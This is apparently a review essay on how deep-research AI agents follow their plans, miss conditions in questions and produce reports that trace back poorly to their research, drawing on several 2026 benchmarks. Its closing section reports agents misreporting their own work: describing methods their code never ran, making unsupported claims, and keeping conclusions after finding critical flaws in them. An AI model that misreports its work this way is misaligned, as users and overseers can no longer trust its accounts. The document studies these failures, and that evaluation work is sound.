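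Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, whose problems are harder and less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Agents there spent much of their effort repeatedly navigating and patching, and often never reached validation. The comparison uses only 31 tasks, chosen because at least one of the models had solved them, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop would be expected if part of the good compliance on the easier set came from familiarity.

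### Plans that the agents write themselves

The tests by Oota and colleagues are closer to deep research in that the model writes its own plan, as deep-research systems usually do. In their Plan+ReAct condition, a model chooses a type of plan and writes it out, and an ordinary ReAct loop of reasoning and tool calls then receives the plan as text. The tasks come from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (134 household tasks in a text simulation), Mind2Web (1,341 tasks on websites), WebArena (204 web tasks) and SWE-bench Verified. The team tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and repeated the runs with three random seeds.

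The table shows the percentage of runs that passed the strict check. Each cell gives the lowest and highest of the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | 1–3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
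| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45% for three of the benchmarks, which is too narrow because Gemma-4-26B passed only 12.1% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSeek-V4 passed 67.9% of the time on WebArena. The exact WebArena values are somewhat uncertain, since the paper's discussion gives higher figures than its table.

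Agents did much worse on longer plans, but part of the decline is arithmetic. If an agent has an 80% chance of carrying out each step as planned, and the steps are independent, it will complete a five-step plan 33% of the time ($0.8^5$) and a ten-step plan 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). DeepSeek-V4's results on Mind2Web are close to this pattern: 39% for four or five steps, 31% for six or seven, and 10% for eight to ten. An agent can therefore look far less faithful on a long plan even though it is just as reliable at each step.

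Some of the declines are too steep for that explanation. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B's pass rate fell from 50% for plans with four or five steps to 5% for plans with six or seven. Its longer plans also tended to be hierarchical, with subgoals that have steps of their own. These hierarchical plans averaged 10 steps and passed less than 1% of the time, while its sequential plans averaged 4.3 steps and passed 49% of the time. Each run was also limited to 24 actions, which left little room for detours in a long plan. The difference in plan type and the action limit make it hard to tell how much of the decline comes from length itself.

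One logged ALFWorld run illustrates how an agent can stray from its plan. The agent had written two alternative routes, both of which ended with heating a tomato in the microwave and putting it in the garbage can. It found the tomato and heated it. Then it opened the microwave, examined it, switched it on again, took the tomato out and heated it a second time. These later actions each made some sense for an agent at a microwave, but none advanced the plan, and in 20 recorded actions the agent never went to the garbage can.

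The individual verdicts behind these percentages are less reliable than they may look in the table. Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 ALFWorld runs. The two agreed on 71 of them, a kappa of 0.35, and the software's agreement with each person was slightly lower, at 0.31 and 0.34. The researchers see this as support for the software, since its agreement with people is about as high as people's agreement with one another. That is fair, but it also means that people often disagree about whether a run followed its plan, even in a simulated environment. The large differences between short and long plans are probably real, but differences of a few points between models may be noise.

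### Software that enforces the plan

The same team tested whether a plan's structure is better preserved when software controls the order of work. In Planning-as-Routing, the model first chooses one of four types of plan, and a fixed rule sends the task to a program built for that type. A predefined plan runs from start to finish without changes. In a sequential plan, the model can revise the remaining steps after each result. In a hierarchical plan, a coordinating agent splits the task into subgoals and gives them to workers. In the search type, the system writes up to four competing plans and tries each one from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best attempt.

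These programs keep to the structure by design, so the interesting result is whether tasks turn out better. The team also ran every program on every task, which shows how well each would have done if the model had no choice. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4:

| Benchmark | No written plan | Plan as text | Program chosen by the model | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.92 (search) |
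| SWE-bench Verified | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.44 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 (search) |

A written plan alone helped DeepSeek-V4 very little, but enforcing the structure nearly doubled its success rate on ALFWorld, to 0.92, and added 0.08 on SWE-bench Verified. Those gains came from the best of four programs for each benchmark, which the researchers could identify only after trying them all. When the model chose the program itself, the gains were smaller, and there was none on WebArena. Across the models and benchmarks, there was no reliable evidence that the choices suited individual tasks better than the same mix of choices assigned at random.

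The search program has an advantage because it gets several attempts at each task. To allow for this, Oota and colleagues ran the loop without a plan three times and had the same kind of judge pick the best attempt. On ALFWorld, that raised DeepSeek-V4 from 0.44 to 0.53, still far below 0.92, so extra attempts explain only a small part of that result. They explain more on SWE-bench Verified, where three attempts without a plan reached 0.41, only 0.03 below the best program. The programs also differ from the plain loop in ways other than fidelity to a plan. They add replanning, workers or a judge, and the hierarchical and search types generally use more computation. The comparison is good evidence that how a system executes a plan matters, but it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from adherence alone.

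A system that is made to follow its plan in order may still not finish it. On SWE-bench Verified, in results from one seed, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans had an average of 13.7 parts, of which the system completed 2.0 before its budget ran out. It completed the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks. This program had the highest success rate on the benchmark, but it would have ranked last if quality were judged by the share of steps completed. The model had evidently planned far more than it needed.

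Unfinished steps in a plan may not matter for a coding task, because tests show whether the repair works, but a research report has no such test.

### How much of this applies to deep research

Jia and colleagues examined the trajectories that come closest to direct evidence. These show Open Deep-Research, an agent published by the AI company Hugging Face, working on GAIA, a benchmark of difficult real-world questions. A manager agent writes a high-level plan and delegates parts of it to a search agent. The search agent plans its own part, makes up to four tool calls, and then updates its plan.

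Human annotators had found 570 errors by this agent in 117 of these trajectories. Jia and colleagues sorted the errors by cause, assigning some to more than one. A failure to follow the plan was involved in 126 errors (22%), and a bad plan in 31 (5%). Annotators had rated 74% of the failures to follow the plan as high-impact, compared with 47% of all errors.

In one example, the search agent planned to go through every page of a list of paper submissions and open every candidate, but it gave its final answer without doing so. In another, the first step was to find a climate report online, but the agent skipped that step and tried to open a file whose name it had assumed. A user would have trouble noticing either mistake in a finished report.

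These counts show that the agent departs from its plans and that the departures matter, but they do not give the share of plans it followed, because the annotators recorded errors rather than every completed step. The agent also dates from 2025, and GAIA questions call for a single answer rather than a long report.

The coding, web and household studies offer tentative evidence about deep research, because many deep-research systems also give a model its plan as text and let it choose the next action. In the studies, this arrangement did not ensure that agents followed the plan, and they rarely carried out long plans in full. Oota and colleagues also found that enforcing a plan's structure helped most on longer tasks. Enforcement might therefore help in deep research, where a run with 80 searches is far longer than their limit of 24 actions.

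The percentages do not carry over to deep-research systems. Several of the models are small, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. Better models probably follow instructions more reliably, though their tasks in commercial systems are also longer. Liu and colleagues say their method can be used in other fields if someone defines the phases and a way to assign actions to them. Assigning actions is fairly easy in coding, because editing a file looks different from running a test, but in research nearly every action is a search or a page visit. A query such as "Lyon bakery equipment grant small business 2027 deadline" could belong to step B, C or E, and a single page might complete all three. A judge model would have to assign each action to a step, and two people might well disagree about its choices.

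The order of steps also matters less in research than in coding, where an agent cannot validate a patch before writing it. In the bakery's plan, steps C to E depend on A and B, but the system can look at ovens or deadlines first. Some systems send several workers to search at the same time, which leaves no single order to score.

Unplanned searches are even harder to judge. Search F, for tax credits, lowers the bakery's phase fidelity but might lead to the best funding available. Liu and colleagues advise against treating compliance as a target to maximize, since an agent can have good reasons to adapt its plan. For the bakery, F is a problem only if it takes time the system needed for D and E, or if the report wrongly implies that the system also did those steps.

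## Do the plan and the searches cover every condition in the question?

The plan and the searches often miss conditions in the question, and a system can miss one even if it follows its plan exactly. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on how often this happens. It examined whole trajectories from six deep-research systems on 100 difficult questions. The systems rarely did anything irrelevant, but they took no action that addressed between 4% and 28% of the conditions.

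Language models drop conditions even when they do no research. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) calls this intent hallucination. For example, a user asks for three explorers from Spain who sailed around the world, and GPT-4o names Ferdinand Magellan, who sailed for Spain but was born in Portugal. In the paper's tests, models made more of these errors as questions became more complex. A deep-research system has more chances to drop a condition because it has to keep track of every condition through a plan and dozens of searches.

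### How the benchmark scores a run

Zhan and colleagues call their benchmark DeepHalluBench. "Hallucination" usually means content that a model has made up, but they use the word for errors of four kinds:

| Kind | What counts as an error | Example from the bakery's run |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | An irrelevant action (deviation), or a condition that no action addresses (neglect) | A search on the history of bread, or no search about 2027 |
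| Propagation | A sensible action that rests on an earlier false finding | Looking up the deadline of a scheme the system invented |
| Noise | Useful text that the system retrieves but does not use | Opening a page with the deadline and using only its introduction |
| Grounding | A claim without support (fabrication) or with the wrong citation (misattribution) | Citing a page about ovens for a staff limit |

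Noise and grounding mostly concern how well the searches and the report match, while deviation and neglect concern whether the system pursued the user's question at all.

Most of the products don't offer a convenient log of their runs, so the team wrote programs to extract the visible text from each product's web page and used language models to sort it into rounds of planning, searching and summarizing. A language model then splits the user's question into conditions. Each must be a single, objective requirement that makes sense by itself, so "grants in Lyon that are open in 2027" becomes two conditions. The instructions exclude subjective statements, so a wish for "simple paperwork" might not be included.

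The model also splits the plans into actions. An action is a stated next step, including its qualifiers, so "Search for regional grants that cover electric ovens" is one action even though it addresses two conditions.

The two rates are

$$\text{deviation} = \frac{|A_{\text{deviation}}|}{|A_{\text{total}}|}, \qquad \text{neglect} = \frac{|Q_{\text{total}} \setminus Q_{\text{executed}}|}{|Q_{\text{total}}|}.$$

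$A_{\text{total}}$ is the set of all actions, and $A_{\text{deviation}}$ is the set of irrelevant ones. $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the set of conditions in the question, and $Q_{\text{executed}}$ is the set of those that at least one action addressed. The backslash means "without", so the numerator of the neglect rate counts the conditions that no action addressed.

A judge model classifies actions as relevant or irrelevant using the question, the earlier actions and the related findings. To detect neglected conditions, the software ranks the question's conditions by their relevance to each action. It counts the conditions above the point where relevance drops sharply as addressed.

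In the bakery run from the previous section, the system did A, C and B, then searched for tax credits (F) and stopped. The question has four conditions: Lyon, fewer than ten staff, electric ovens and open in 2027. The searches for national and regional schemes address the place, and the check of size limits addresses the staff. No action addresses the equipment or the date, so neglect is 2/4, or 0.5. Deviation is 0 because tax credits, though not in the plan, are relevant as another way to pay for an oven.

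Neglect would also be 0.5 if the plan had left out steps D and E, on ovens and deadlines, and the system had followed it perfectly. The measure compares actions with the question, not with the displayed plan, so it cannot show whether the planner left out a condition or the system skipped a planned step. The difference is important to users because they can spot and add a missing step before the research starts, but they cannot see in advance that the system will skip a planned one.

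### Results by system

Deviation ranged from 0.004 to 0.039. The runs that the team checked by hand averaged about 155 actions, so these rates would mean roughly one to six irrelevant actions in a run of that length. However, the judge's instructions define deviation narrowly as "a completely irrelevant tangent", such as researching medieval banking rules for a question about the 2008 financial crisis. Extracting, formatting or summarizing information never counts as deviation. The low rates therefore show that the systems stayed on the topic, which is easier than staying on the question. For example, a system that spent its whole run on how French firms can finance cleaner equipment would probably score close to 0, although it would have answered a much broader question than the bakery's.

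Neglect was lowest for OpenAI, at 0.04, and highest for Salesforce's open-source system, at 0.28. Salesforce's system retrieved less material than the others and ignored less of what it found. Zhan and colleagues suggest that this cautious approach reduces noise but makes it harder to satisfy several conditions at once.

An average of this kind may not show how many users get an incomplete search. If a system lost each condition independently, it would pursue all four conditions of a question 85% of the time at a neglect rate of 0.04 ($0.96^4$), but only 27% of the time at 0.28 ($0.72^4$). Real losses probably cluster in the harder questions, so the true shares may be higher. Still, one lost condition can spoil a result. *DeepPlanning* (2026) tested agents on writing travel itineraries. The best model produced a fully correct itinerary in only 35% of cases, although models often met most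 of the individual requirements. A single failure, such as going over the budget, could make the whole itinerary useless, just as a grant that meets every condition except the date is useless to the bakery.

The neglect rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because Zhan and colleagues chose questions that provoke errors. They ran two other open-source systems on 322 candidate questions from three existing collections and kept the 75 with the worst scores. The remaining 25 are puzzles they altered to have no answer. Half of the final set asks for a short, exact answer. These questions produced more intent errors than the requests for reports, which are closer to how people use the products.

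Comparisons between products are also uncertain, because the scores depend on what each product displays. xAI's Grok does not show its planning, so it has no score for deviation or neglect. Among the rest, a product can get credit for announcing "next I will check the deadlines" even if it never checks them, and may get none if it checks them without saying so. The team's analysis of how errors spread covered only Google's Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce, because the other products did not show enough of their intermediate work. The neglect scores for Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen are therefore probably based on less complete records.

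The scoring seems reasonably careful. Two specialists annotated 20 trajectories from outside the benchmark and agreed well before discussing their differences (a kappa of 0.83). They found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed in the first round, and in 4% after the team had rewritten its prompts twice. But the team appears to have refined the prompts on the same 20 trajectories, so the error rate on new ones is probably higher.

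The ranking is also out of date. Since Zhan and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on January 30, 2026, OpenAI has replaced the product they tested, and other products now run on different models. The study is more useful as evidence of a type of failure than as a guide to which product covers the most conditions today.

### Pursuing a condition without meeting it

A neglect score of 0 requires only one action per condition, regardless of what that action finds or whether it is used. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of coverage reveals about the answer. They turned 1,350 runs from five search agents into graphs showing which results the agent used in later searches and in its final answer. They then scored each run's coverage of the conditions twice, once counting every search and once counting only those that contributed to the answer.

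They evaluated each score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Questions | Any search counts | Only searches behind the answer count |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, where one clue leads to the next | 0.459 | 0.764 |
| WebWalker-Hard, where clues can be checked separately | 0.568 | 0.680 |

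On BrowseComp, whether an agent had searched for every condition at some point did not help predict whether its answer was right. On WebWalker-Hard, coverage anywhere in the run helped slightly, and coverage in the searches behind the answer helped more. The bakery's conditions are more like WebWalker-Hard's, since one can check a scheme's size limit and its deadline separately. Both benchmarks' questions have definite answers, so the results may not transfer to open-ended reports. They do suggest that low neglect is weak evidence that a system applied the conditions.

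Part of the reason may be that test questions often contain more clues than an agent needs. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) uses a notation that makes this clear. Let $C_q$ be all the conditions in a question, and let $\mathrm{Ans}(P)$ be the set of candidates that satisfy every condition in a subset $P$. Dropping a condition can never shrink the set of possible answers:

$$P \subseteq C_q \quad \Rightarrow \quad \mathrm{Ans}(C_q) \subseteq \mathrm{Ans}(P).$$

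If three of five clues already identify one person, the other two don't change the answer, and an agent can safely ignore them. In the bakery's question, however, dropping the date adds schemes that close in 2026, and dropping the staff limit adds schemes for large firms. An agent that drops these conditions correctly answers a more general question than the one the bakery asked.

An agent may use a condition in the right place and still not revise its answer. In one run that Sang and colleagues examined, the agent linked the clues to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without evidence. It then kept collecting facts about him, although some of what it found contradicted the question. The run scored well because the conditions appeared throughout the chain of searches that led to the wrong answer.

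*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found that errors with conditions were more common around decisions, when the agent settles on a candidate, than during retrieval. Its annotations cover 2,790 trajectories from two agent frameworks running three models from 2025. Missed checks were less common than gaps in evidence, but runs that contained them were more likely to fail. Of the successful runs, 36.9% contained at least one process error, so a correct answer does not show that the agent checked everything.

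Agents can learn to detect such gaps. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) presents a selected example in which its agent stopped at turn 20 of a multi-condition search, determined that its evidence supported only some of the conditions, and began to verify them. It found the right answer, while a baseline model kept searching broadly and gave a wrong one after 48 turns. The baseline had settled on the actor Tom Selleck by loosening the question's film-role condition to include a television role.

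### Questions with no answer

DeepHalluBench includes 25 altered questions that test whether a system will report that no answer meets every condition. Zhan and colleagues took questions with known answers and changed one detail in each to make it unanswerable. For example, one original question asks about a university founded between 2000 and 2003 that celebrated ten years of a foreign campus in the early 2020s, and the altered version changes ten years to fifty. The team spent about half an hour on each question to confirm that it had no answer.

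The table gives each result as a number of questions out of 25, calculated from the published rates. The team ran each question twice and counted a success in either run, so the middle column could be off by up to three questions.

| System | Answerable: correct answer | Answerable: system reports no answer | Altered: system reports no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 |
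| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Grok | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Gemini answered all 25 altered questions, and Grok answered 23. Salesforce's system correctly rejected 20, but it gave up just as often when an answer existed, so its high score is weak evidence that it noticed the impossible condition.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that only OpenAI and Perplexity could tell the two types of question apart. But Perplexity rejected more of the answerable questions than of the altered ones. OpenAI and Qwen did reject more of the altered questions, though Qwen answered none of the answerable questions correctly, and OpenAI's difference of three questions could easily be due to chance.

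A wrong answer to an altered question doesn't prove that the system neglected the impossible detail, since it may have searched for that detail and then overlooked the result. It might also have assumed that the user had misremembered something and offered the closest match, which can be helpful if the report says which condition the match fails. If no grant for electric ovens were open in 2027, a report would help the bakery by saying so and then listing schemes that had reopened in past years, but giving the list without that warning would be worse than leaving it out.

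### Early errors and unused evidence

A false finding early in a run can spoil the later work even when the system pursues every condition. Suppose the bakery's system invents a regional grant after its first search. If it then looks up that grant's size limit, eligible ovens and deadline, neglect and deviation will both be 0. Zhan and colleagues count such actions as propagation, which they found relatively rare. Among the errors that led to others in the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% came in the first third of the run. Salesforce's system had more trouble late in the run. The team linked errors by checking whether one statement followed from another, which shows possible dependence but doesn't prove that one error caused the other.

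The team also had a model look for the earliest uncorrected error behind each wrong answer to the short-answer questions. For most systems, that error was most often a fabricated finding in an intermediate summary. Better coverage of the conditions would probably not have corrected most of those answers.

Systems also used far fewer retrieved passages as the run went on, and in the later stages they tended to ignore more valuable material, even when their searches were returning more relevant pages. Zhan and colleagues call this an anchor effect and suggest that agents settle on their early findings. Later pages often repeat what a system has already found, which would make some decline reasonable but would not explain why it ignores better material. If the effect is real, the bakery's step E is especially at risk because it comes last. The system might find the 2027 deadlines but still write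 the report from what it read about the schemes at the start.

A deadline may also appear on only one page, while dozens of pages describe the scheme in general terms. Zhan and colleagues report that systems are more likely to use information that many passages repeat. They grouped similar passages and found that, in the most relevant quarter of the material, systems ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones.

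This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group counts as used if the system uses any passage in it, so larger groups have more chances to count. If a system ignored each passage independently 84% of the time, it would ignore 71% of groups of two ($0.84^2$), even with no preference for repeated information. The measured gap is no bigger than the gap this would produce. A system may well overlook a deadline that only one page mentions, but this comparison does not establish that the lack of repetition is the reason.

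A stronger model barely changed these patterns. When the team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's system and reran 20 questions, the share of late errors fell from 43.4% to 42.7%, and the use of early evidence was almost the same. This suggests that how the software organizes the work is partly responsible. The comparison did not include neglect, so a stronger model might still drop fewer conditions.

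## Does the report reflect the research that was done?

Reports usually include the findings from the research, but they also contain a good deal that does not trace back to it. The main evidence comes from *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the AI company MiroMind, in which Ye, Hu and colleagues tested 13 deep-research systems. On text tasks, the systems scored between 59.6 and 87.0 out of 100 for carrying their main findings into the report. They scored between 36.8 and 63.3 for traceability, which measures whether the report's conclusions have enough support in the recorded research. Low traceability scores are hard to interpret because a statement can be correct even if it is missing from the record of a run.

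### How MiroEval compares a run with its report

MiroEval has 100 tasks, 70 with text only and 30 with attachments such as images, PDFs and spreadsheets. The team modelled 65 of the tasks on what people had asked MiroMind's product during internal testing, and generated the other 35 from current web trends. The 13 systems tested include products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, several from Chinese companies, and three versions of MiroMind's MiroThinker. Ten could handle attachments.

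A language model first breaks the record of a run into small steps, such as a search, a close reading of a page or a change of plan. It extracts the key findings from these steps and compares them with the key findings in the report. A judge model, GPT-5.2, then gives three alignment scores:

- **Findings to report:** did the main findings of the research reach the report?
- **Report to research:** does the research contain enough support for the report's main conclusions?
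- **Contradictions:** did the system notice and deal with sources that disagreed?

Suppose the bakery's system finds on a regional website that one scheme excludes firms that rent their premises. If the report recommends that scheme without mentioning the rule, the findings-to-report score should fall. The report-to-research score should fall if the report says a scheme will reopen in January 2027 but nothing in the run mentions a reopening. The contradictions score covers cases where one page gives a limit of ten staff, another gives twenty, and the report gives ten without mentioning the disagreement.

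The overall process score combines alignment with a rating of the research itself:

$$\text{process score} = \alpha I + (1-\alpha) A.$$

Here $I$ is the intrinsic score, the average of the research's ratings for breadth, depth, refinement, critical thinking and efficiency, and $A$ is the average of the three alignment scores. The published results are consistent with equal weights, or $\alpha = 0.5$. For example, OpenAI's system has an intrinsic score of 72.0 and an alignment score of 74.1, and their average rounds to its process score of 73.1.

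The plan is only one part of the record, and no score measures whether the searches followed it. A system could ignore the plan that the bakery approved, research something else, report that research faithfully and still get the highest alignment score.

### Findings reach the report more reliably than the report traces back

These are the alignment scores on the 70 text tasks:

| System | Findings to report | Report to research | Contradictions |
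|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 87.0 | 63.3 | 86.4 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 83.7 | 59.4 | 82.5 |
| OpenAI | 83.6 | 59.0 | 79.9 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 79.7 | 56.3 | 75.2 |
| MiniMax | 77.4 | 53.0 | 74.3 |
| ChatGLM | 77.1 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| Manus | 75.1 | 51.3 | 76.3 |
| Gemini | 72.9 | 50.6 | 74.4 |
| Claude | 81.0 | 47.1 | 73.5 |
| Kimi | 70.7 | 46.8 | 70.4 |
| Grok | 74.6 | 42.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen | 59.6 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
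| Doubao | 65.7 | 36.8 | 54.2 |

Every system scored higher on including its findings in the report than on limiting the report to what it had found. The gap ranges from 20 points for Qwen to 34 for Claude, which included more of its findings than most systems but scored below average on traceability. The same pattern holds for tasks with attachments, where systems scored 61.7 to 86.6 on findings to report and 39.3 to 63.4 on report to research.

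The published figures are probably average ratings multiplied by ten, not percentages of statements. According to the project's code repository, MiroMind's *MiroEval*, a language model scores the process from 1 to 10. OpenAI's 59.0 would then mean that the judge typically gave its reports about 6 out of 10 for traceability, not that 41% of the statements lacked support. The judge may also be stricter in one direction than in the other, so the size of the gap does not measure how much of a report is untraceable.

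The findings-to-report scores may also overstate how thorough the systems are. They cover what a system established during its research, so a page it opened but ignored may not count against it. Zhan and colleagues found that systems used less and less of the material they retrieved as a run went on.

*APTInvestBench* (2026) measures lost evidence more exactly, though in another field. Its agents investigate cyberattacks by querying security records, and software can check whether the records cited in a report are enough to establish each attack action. When the researchers restricted the available records, the reports of eleven models lost support for some actions. In 72.7% of these losses, the agents had not retrieved enough evidence. In the other 27.3%, they had retrieved all the evidence they needed but failed to cite it, and under a different restriction this share was 55.6%. More searching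 would not help when a system finds the evidence it needs but leaves it out of the report.

### What an untraceable statement may be

Ye and colleagues write in their blog post, also titled *MiroEval* (2026), that models "routinely make things up when writing". They then name three possible causes of the low traceability scores: reasoning that the system did not write out, steps missing from the log, and invention. The scores do not show which of these caused them, so the claim that models routinely make things up is too strong.

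Suppose the bakery's report includes a warning to apply for the grant before ordering the oven. The model may have learned in training that grants often work this way, or it may have inferred the rule from several pages without recording the inference. It may have read the rule on a page that the product did not display, or it may have made the rule up. In all of these cases, the judge sees a conclusion with no recorded support. The warning could help the bakery if the rule is real, but following it could waste a month if the model made it up.

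Missing records are a plausible explanation for these gaps. The team collected the runs through each product's ordinary web interface, and where a product showed no structured record, they reconstructed one from whatever was visible. A product that displays less of its work would therefore tend to look less traceable, even if it did the same research. Consistent with this, Grok, whose planning Zhan and colleagues could not see, has the second-largest gap in the table, at 32 points. But Grok's reports were also the least accurate of the 13, so missing records are unlikely to explain its whole gap.

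MiroEval's separate fact check used another agent to split each report into statements and look for evidence on the web. Of 4,001 statements in OpenAI's text reports, the agent judged 170 (4%) to be wrong and could not verify 496 (12%). If a large part of those reports was untraceable, most of that part must have been true or uncheckable, because there were too few false statements to account for it. The comparison is rough, since traceability concerns the main conclusions, which may include advice and interpretation that a fact check does not cover.

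Across the 13 systems, however, the published scores for traceability and accuracy are strongly correlated (about 0.82), which suggests that some of the untraceable material is wrong or invented. Qwen is the clearest exception, with the second-lowest traceability but slightly above-average accuracy.

Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, found a similar mismatch for citations in three open-source systems. Smolagents Open Deep Research scored under 5 out of 100 for citing its claims properly, mainly because it rarely cited a source for a claim, but it had the highest factual accuracy of the three. LangChain's system scored highest on citations, at 16, and had the lowest accuracy. DREAM evaluates only finished reports, not the research behind them, so it cannot establish where the uncited claims came from.

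The same team also tested the opposite case by replacing correct claims with plausible false ones, each with a citation that matched it. The citation score from DeepResearch Bench stayed the same however many claims they replaced, while the score from a check that searched for independent evidence fell steadily. If the bakery's system cites an outdated page for a 2027 deadline, readers will be able to trace the deadline to its source, but it will be wrong.

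Citations can also give a much more favourable picture than the research record. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, an evaluation published a month before MiroEval, scored OpenAI's system at 0.96 out of 1 for grounding its claims in evidence, and Gemini at 0.97. The grounding score is

$$\mathcal{G}_E = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(c_i \mid E_i) \right)^{1/N},$$

where $P(c_i \mid E_i)$ is a model's estimate of the probability that the cited evidence $E_i$ supports claim $c_i$. One bad claim lowers the result sharply. If nine claims score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the answer as a whole gets only 0.73, so an average of 0.96 leaves little room for unsupported claims.

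This is consistent with MiroEval because the two evaluations compare different things. TRACE compares a claim with the evidence cited for it, whether or not the system had recorded that finding during its research. In Anthropic's design, for example, a separate agent adds the citations near the end, so a claim can have a good source even if it played no part in the recorded research. TRACE also uses questions with known answers and, in its published procedure, calculates grounding only after a correct answer. Both choices probably raise the scores.

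*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that even a complete log of actions would not make a report traceable enough. Each key claim should link to the specific evidence for it, and the links should show where sources disagree. For the bakery, this would mean linking each closing date to the passage that gives it, which would be more useful than a history of 80 searches. A later benchmark, *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), scores the links between evidence and report. It found that deep research was about as traceable as ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, or more so. The advantage came mostly from filtering out irrelevant evidence, and less from finding additional evidence.

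### How far the scores can be trusted

MiroMind built both the benchmark and the system that came first on it. The tasks modelled on its own users may suit its products. MiroThinker-H1 had a higher overall score than OpenAI on the 35 text tasks of this kind (76.0 to 74.2), but a slightly lower one on the 35 text tasks from web trends (79.0 to 79.3). MiroMind's two roles are a good reason to ignore the order of the top few systems, but a weaker reason to doubt the gap between the two directions of alignment, since its own systems have that gap too.

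The choice of judge affects the absolute scores more than the ranking. When Ye and colleagues rescored six systems with Gemini models as judges, the overall scores rose by 13 to 17 points and the process scores by 17 to 21. The overall ranking did not change, although OpenAI and MiroThinker-1.7 swapped places in the process ranking.

The team did not publish separate alignment scores from the second judge, but a lower bound for traceability can be estimated. OpenAI's process score rose to 90.2 under that judge. If its alignment average was also about 90, its traceability score must have been at least about 70, because the other two alignment scores cannot exceed 100. The first judge had given it 59.0 for traceability. The finding that reports are less than fully traceable is therefore fairly secure, but the exact level is uncertain.

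Human judges have not settled whether the reports reflect the research either. Five volunteers ranked ten systems on five tasks after seeing both the research and the reports, and their ranking was close to MiroEval's. But they ranked the systems by overall quality and did not say which conclusions they could trace to the research.

Judge models also have difficulty tracing claims through a long run. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 complete deep-research runs and asked it to mark the harmful steps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful steps found with the share of flags that are correct, was only 34 out of 100. Listing the agent's claims first and then looking for support for each one raised the score to 52. MiroEval's extraction of key findings might help in the same way, but it is hard to know how many links its judge misses without human labels for traceability.

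Ye and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between the process score and a combined score for report quality and factual accuracy, and conclude that a good process reliably predicts a good outcome. Part of the correlation may arise because half of the process score measures alignment, which already depends on the report. The comparison also covers only 13 systems, three of which are closely related versions of MiroThinker. A recalculation from the published text-task scores gives a correlation of about 0.86 for all 13 systems and 0.77 without the MiroThinker versions. Products that do better research probably do write better reports, but this comparison cannot show that good research makes a particular report good, let alone that following a plan improves it.

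### Reports that misdescribe their own method

Some untraceable statements are about the research itself. The bakery's report might begin with a claim that the system reviewed every national and regional scheme and checked the 2027 deadlines, even though it never carried out step E. That claim would do more damage than one wrong deadline, because the bakery would use it to decide how much to trust the whole list.

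The most detailed evidence that agents misreport their methods comes from agents that do scientific research by writing and running code. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks drawn from published science. The agents had to find literature, run experiments, write a report and review it. A judge agent then compared each report with the code, logs and data from its run.

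In 72.1% of the 800 runs, the agent described a method that its code did not implement. In 60.5%, it made a claim that nothing in the run supported. Fei and colleagues conclude that an agent tends to write up "the work it meant to do rather than the work it did". These percentages count runs with at least one such problem, so they do not measure how much of each report was false. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75). A single model call that read only the transcript agreed with them less (0.53).

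In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. On a task about forecasting demand for heating and cooling, one agent found that its baseline, the simple method used for comparison, was broken. Fixing it would have taken one line of code, but the agent left it as it was and opened the report's abstract with the faulty comparison.

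Web research differs from this because many deep-research reports have no section on method, and there is usually no code to check them against. But the same mistake could easily happen when the model that writes the report is given the plan, as in NVIDIA's design. The plan already describes the work, so the model can turn "Check the deadlines for 2027" into "We checked the deadlines for 2027" by changing a few words.

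Better models may solve only part of the problem. Invented sources and other hallucinated evidence appeared in 13 of 100 runs with one model and 61 with another. Invented results appeared in 3 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. Claims that went beyond the work, however, were about equally common in all eight combinations. Fei and colleagues argue that the agents can catch such claims but are not required to compare the report with the run before finishing it. This seems right for a skipped step, which is easy to find in a log, but they did not test whether such a requirement would work.

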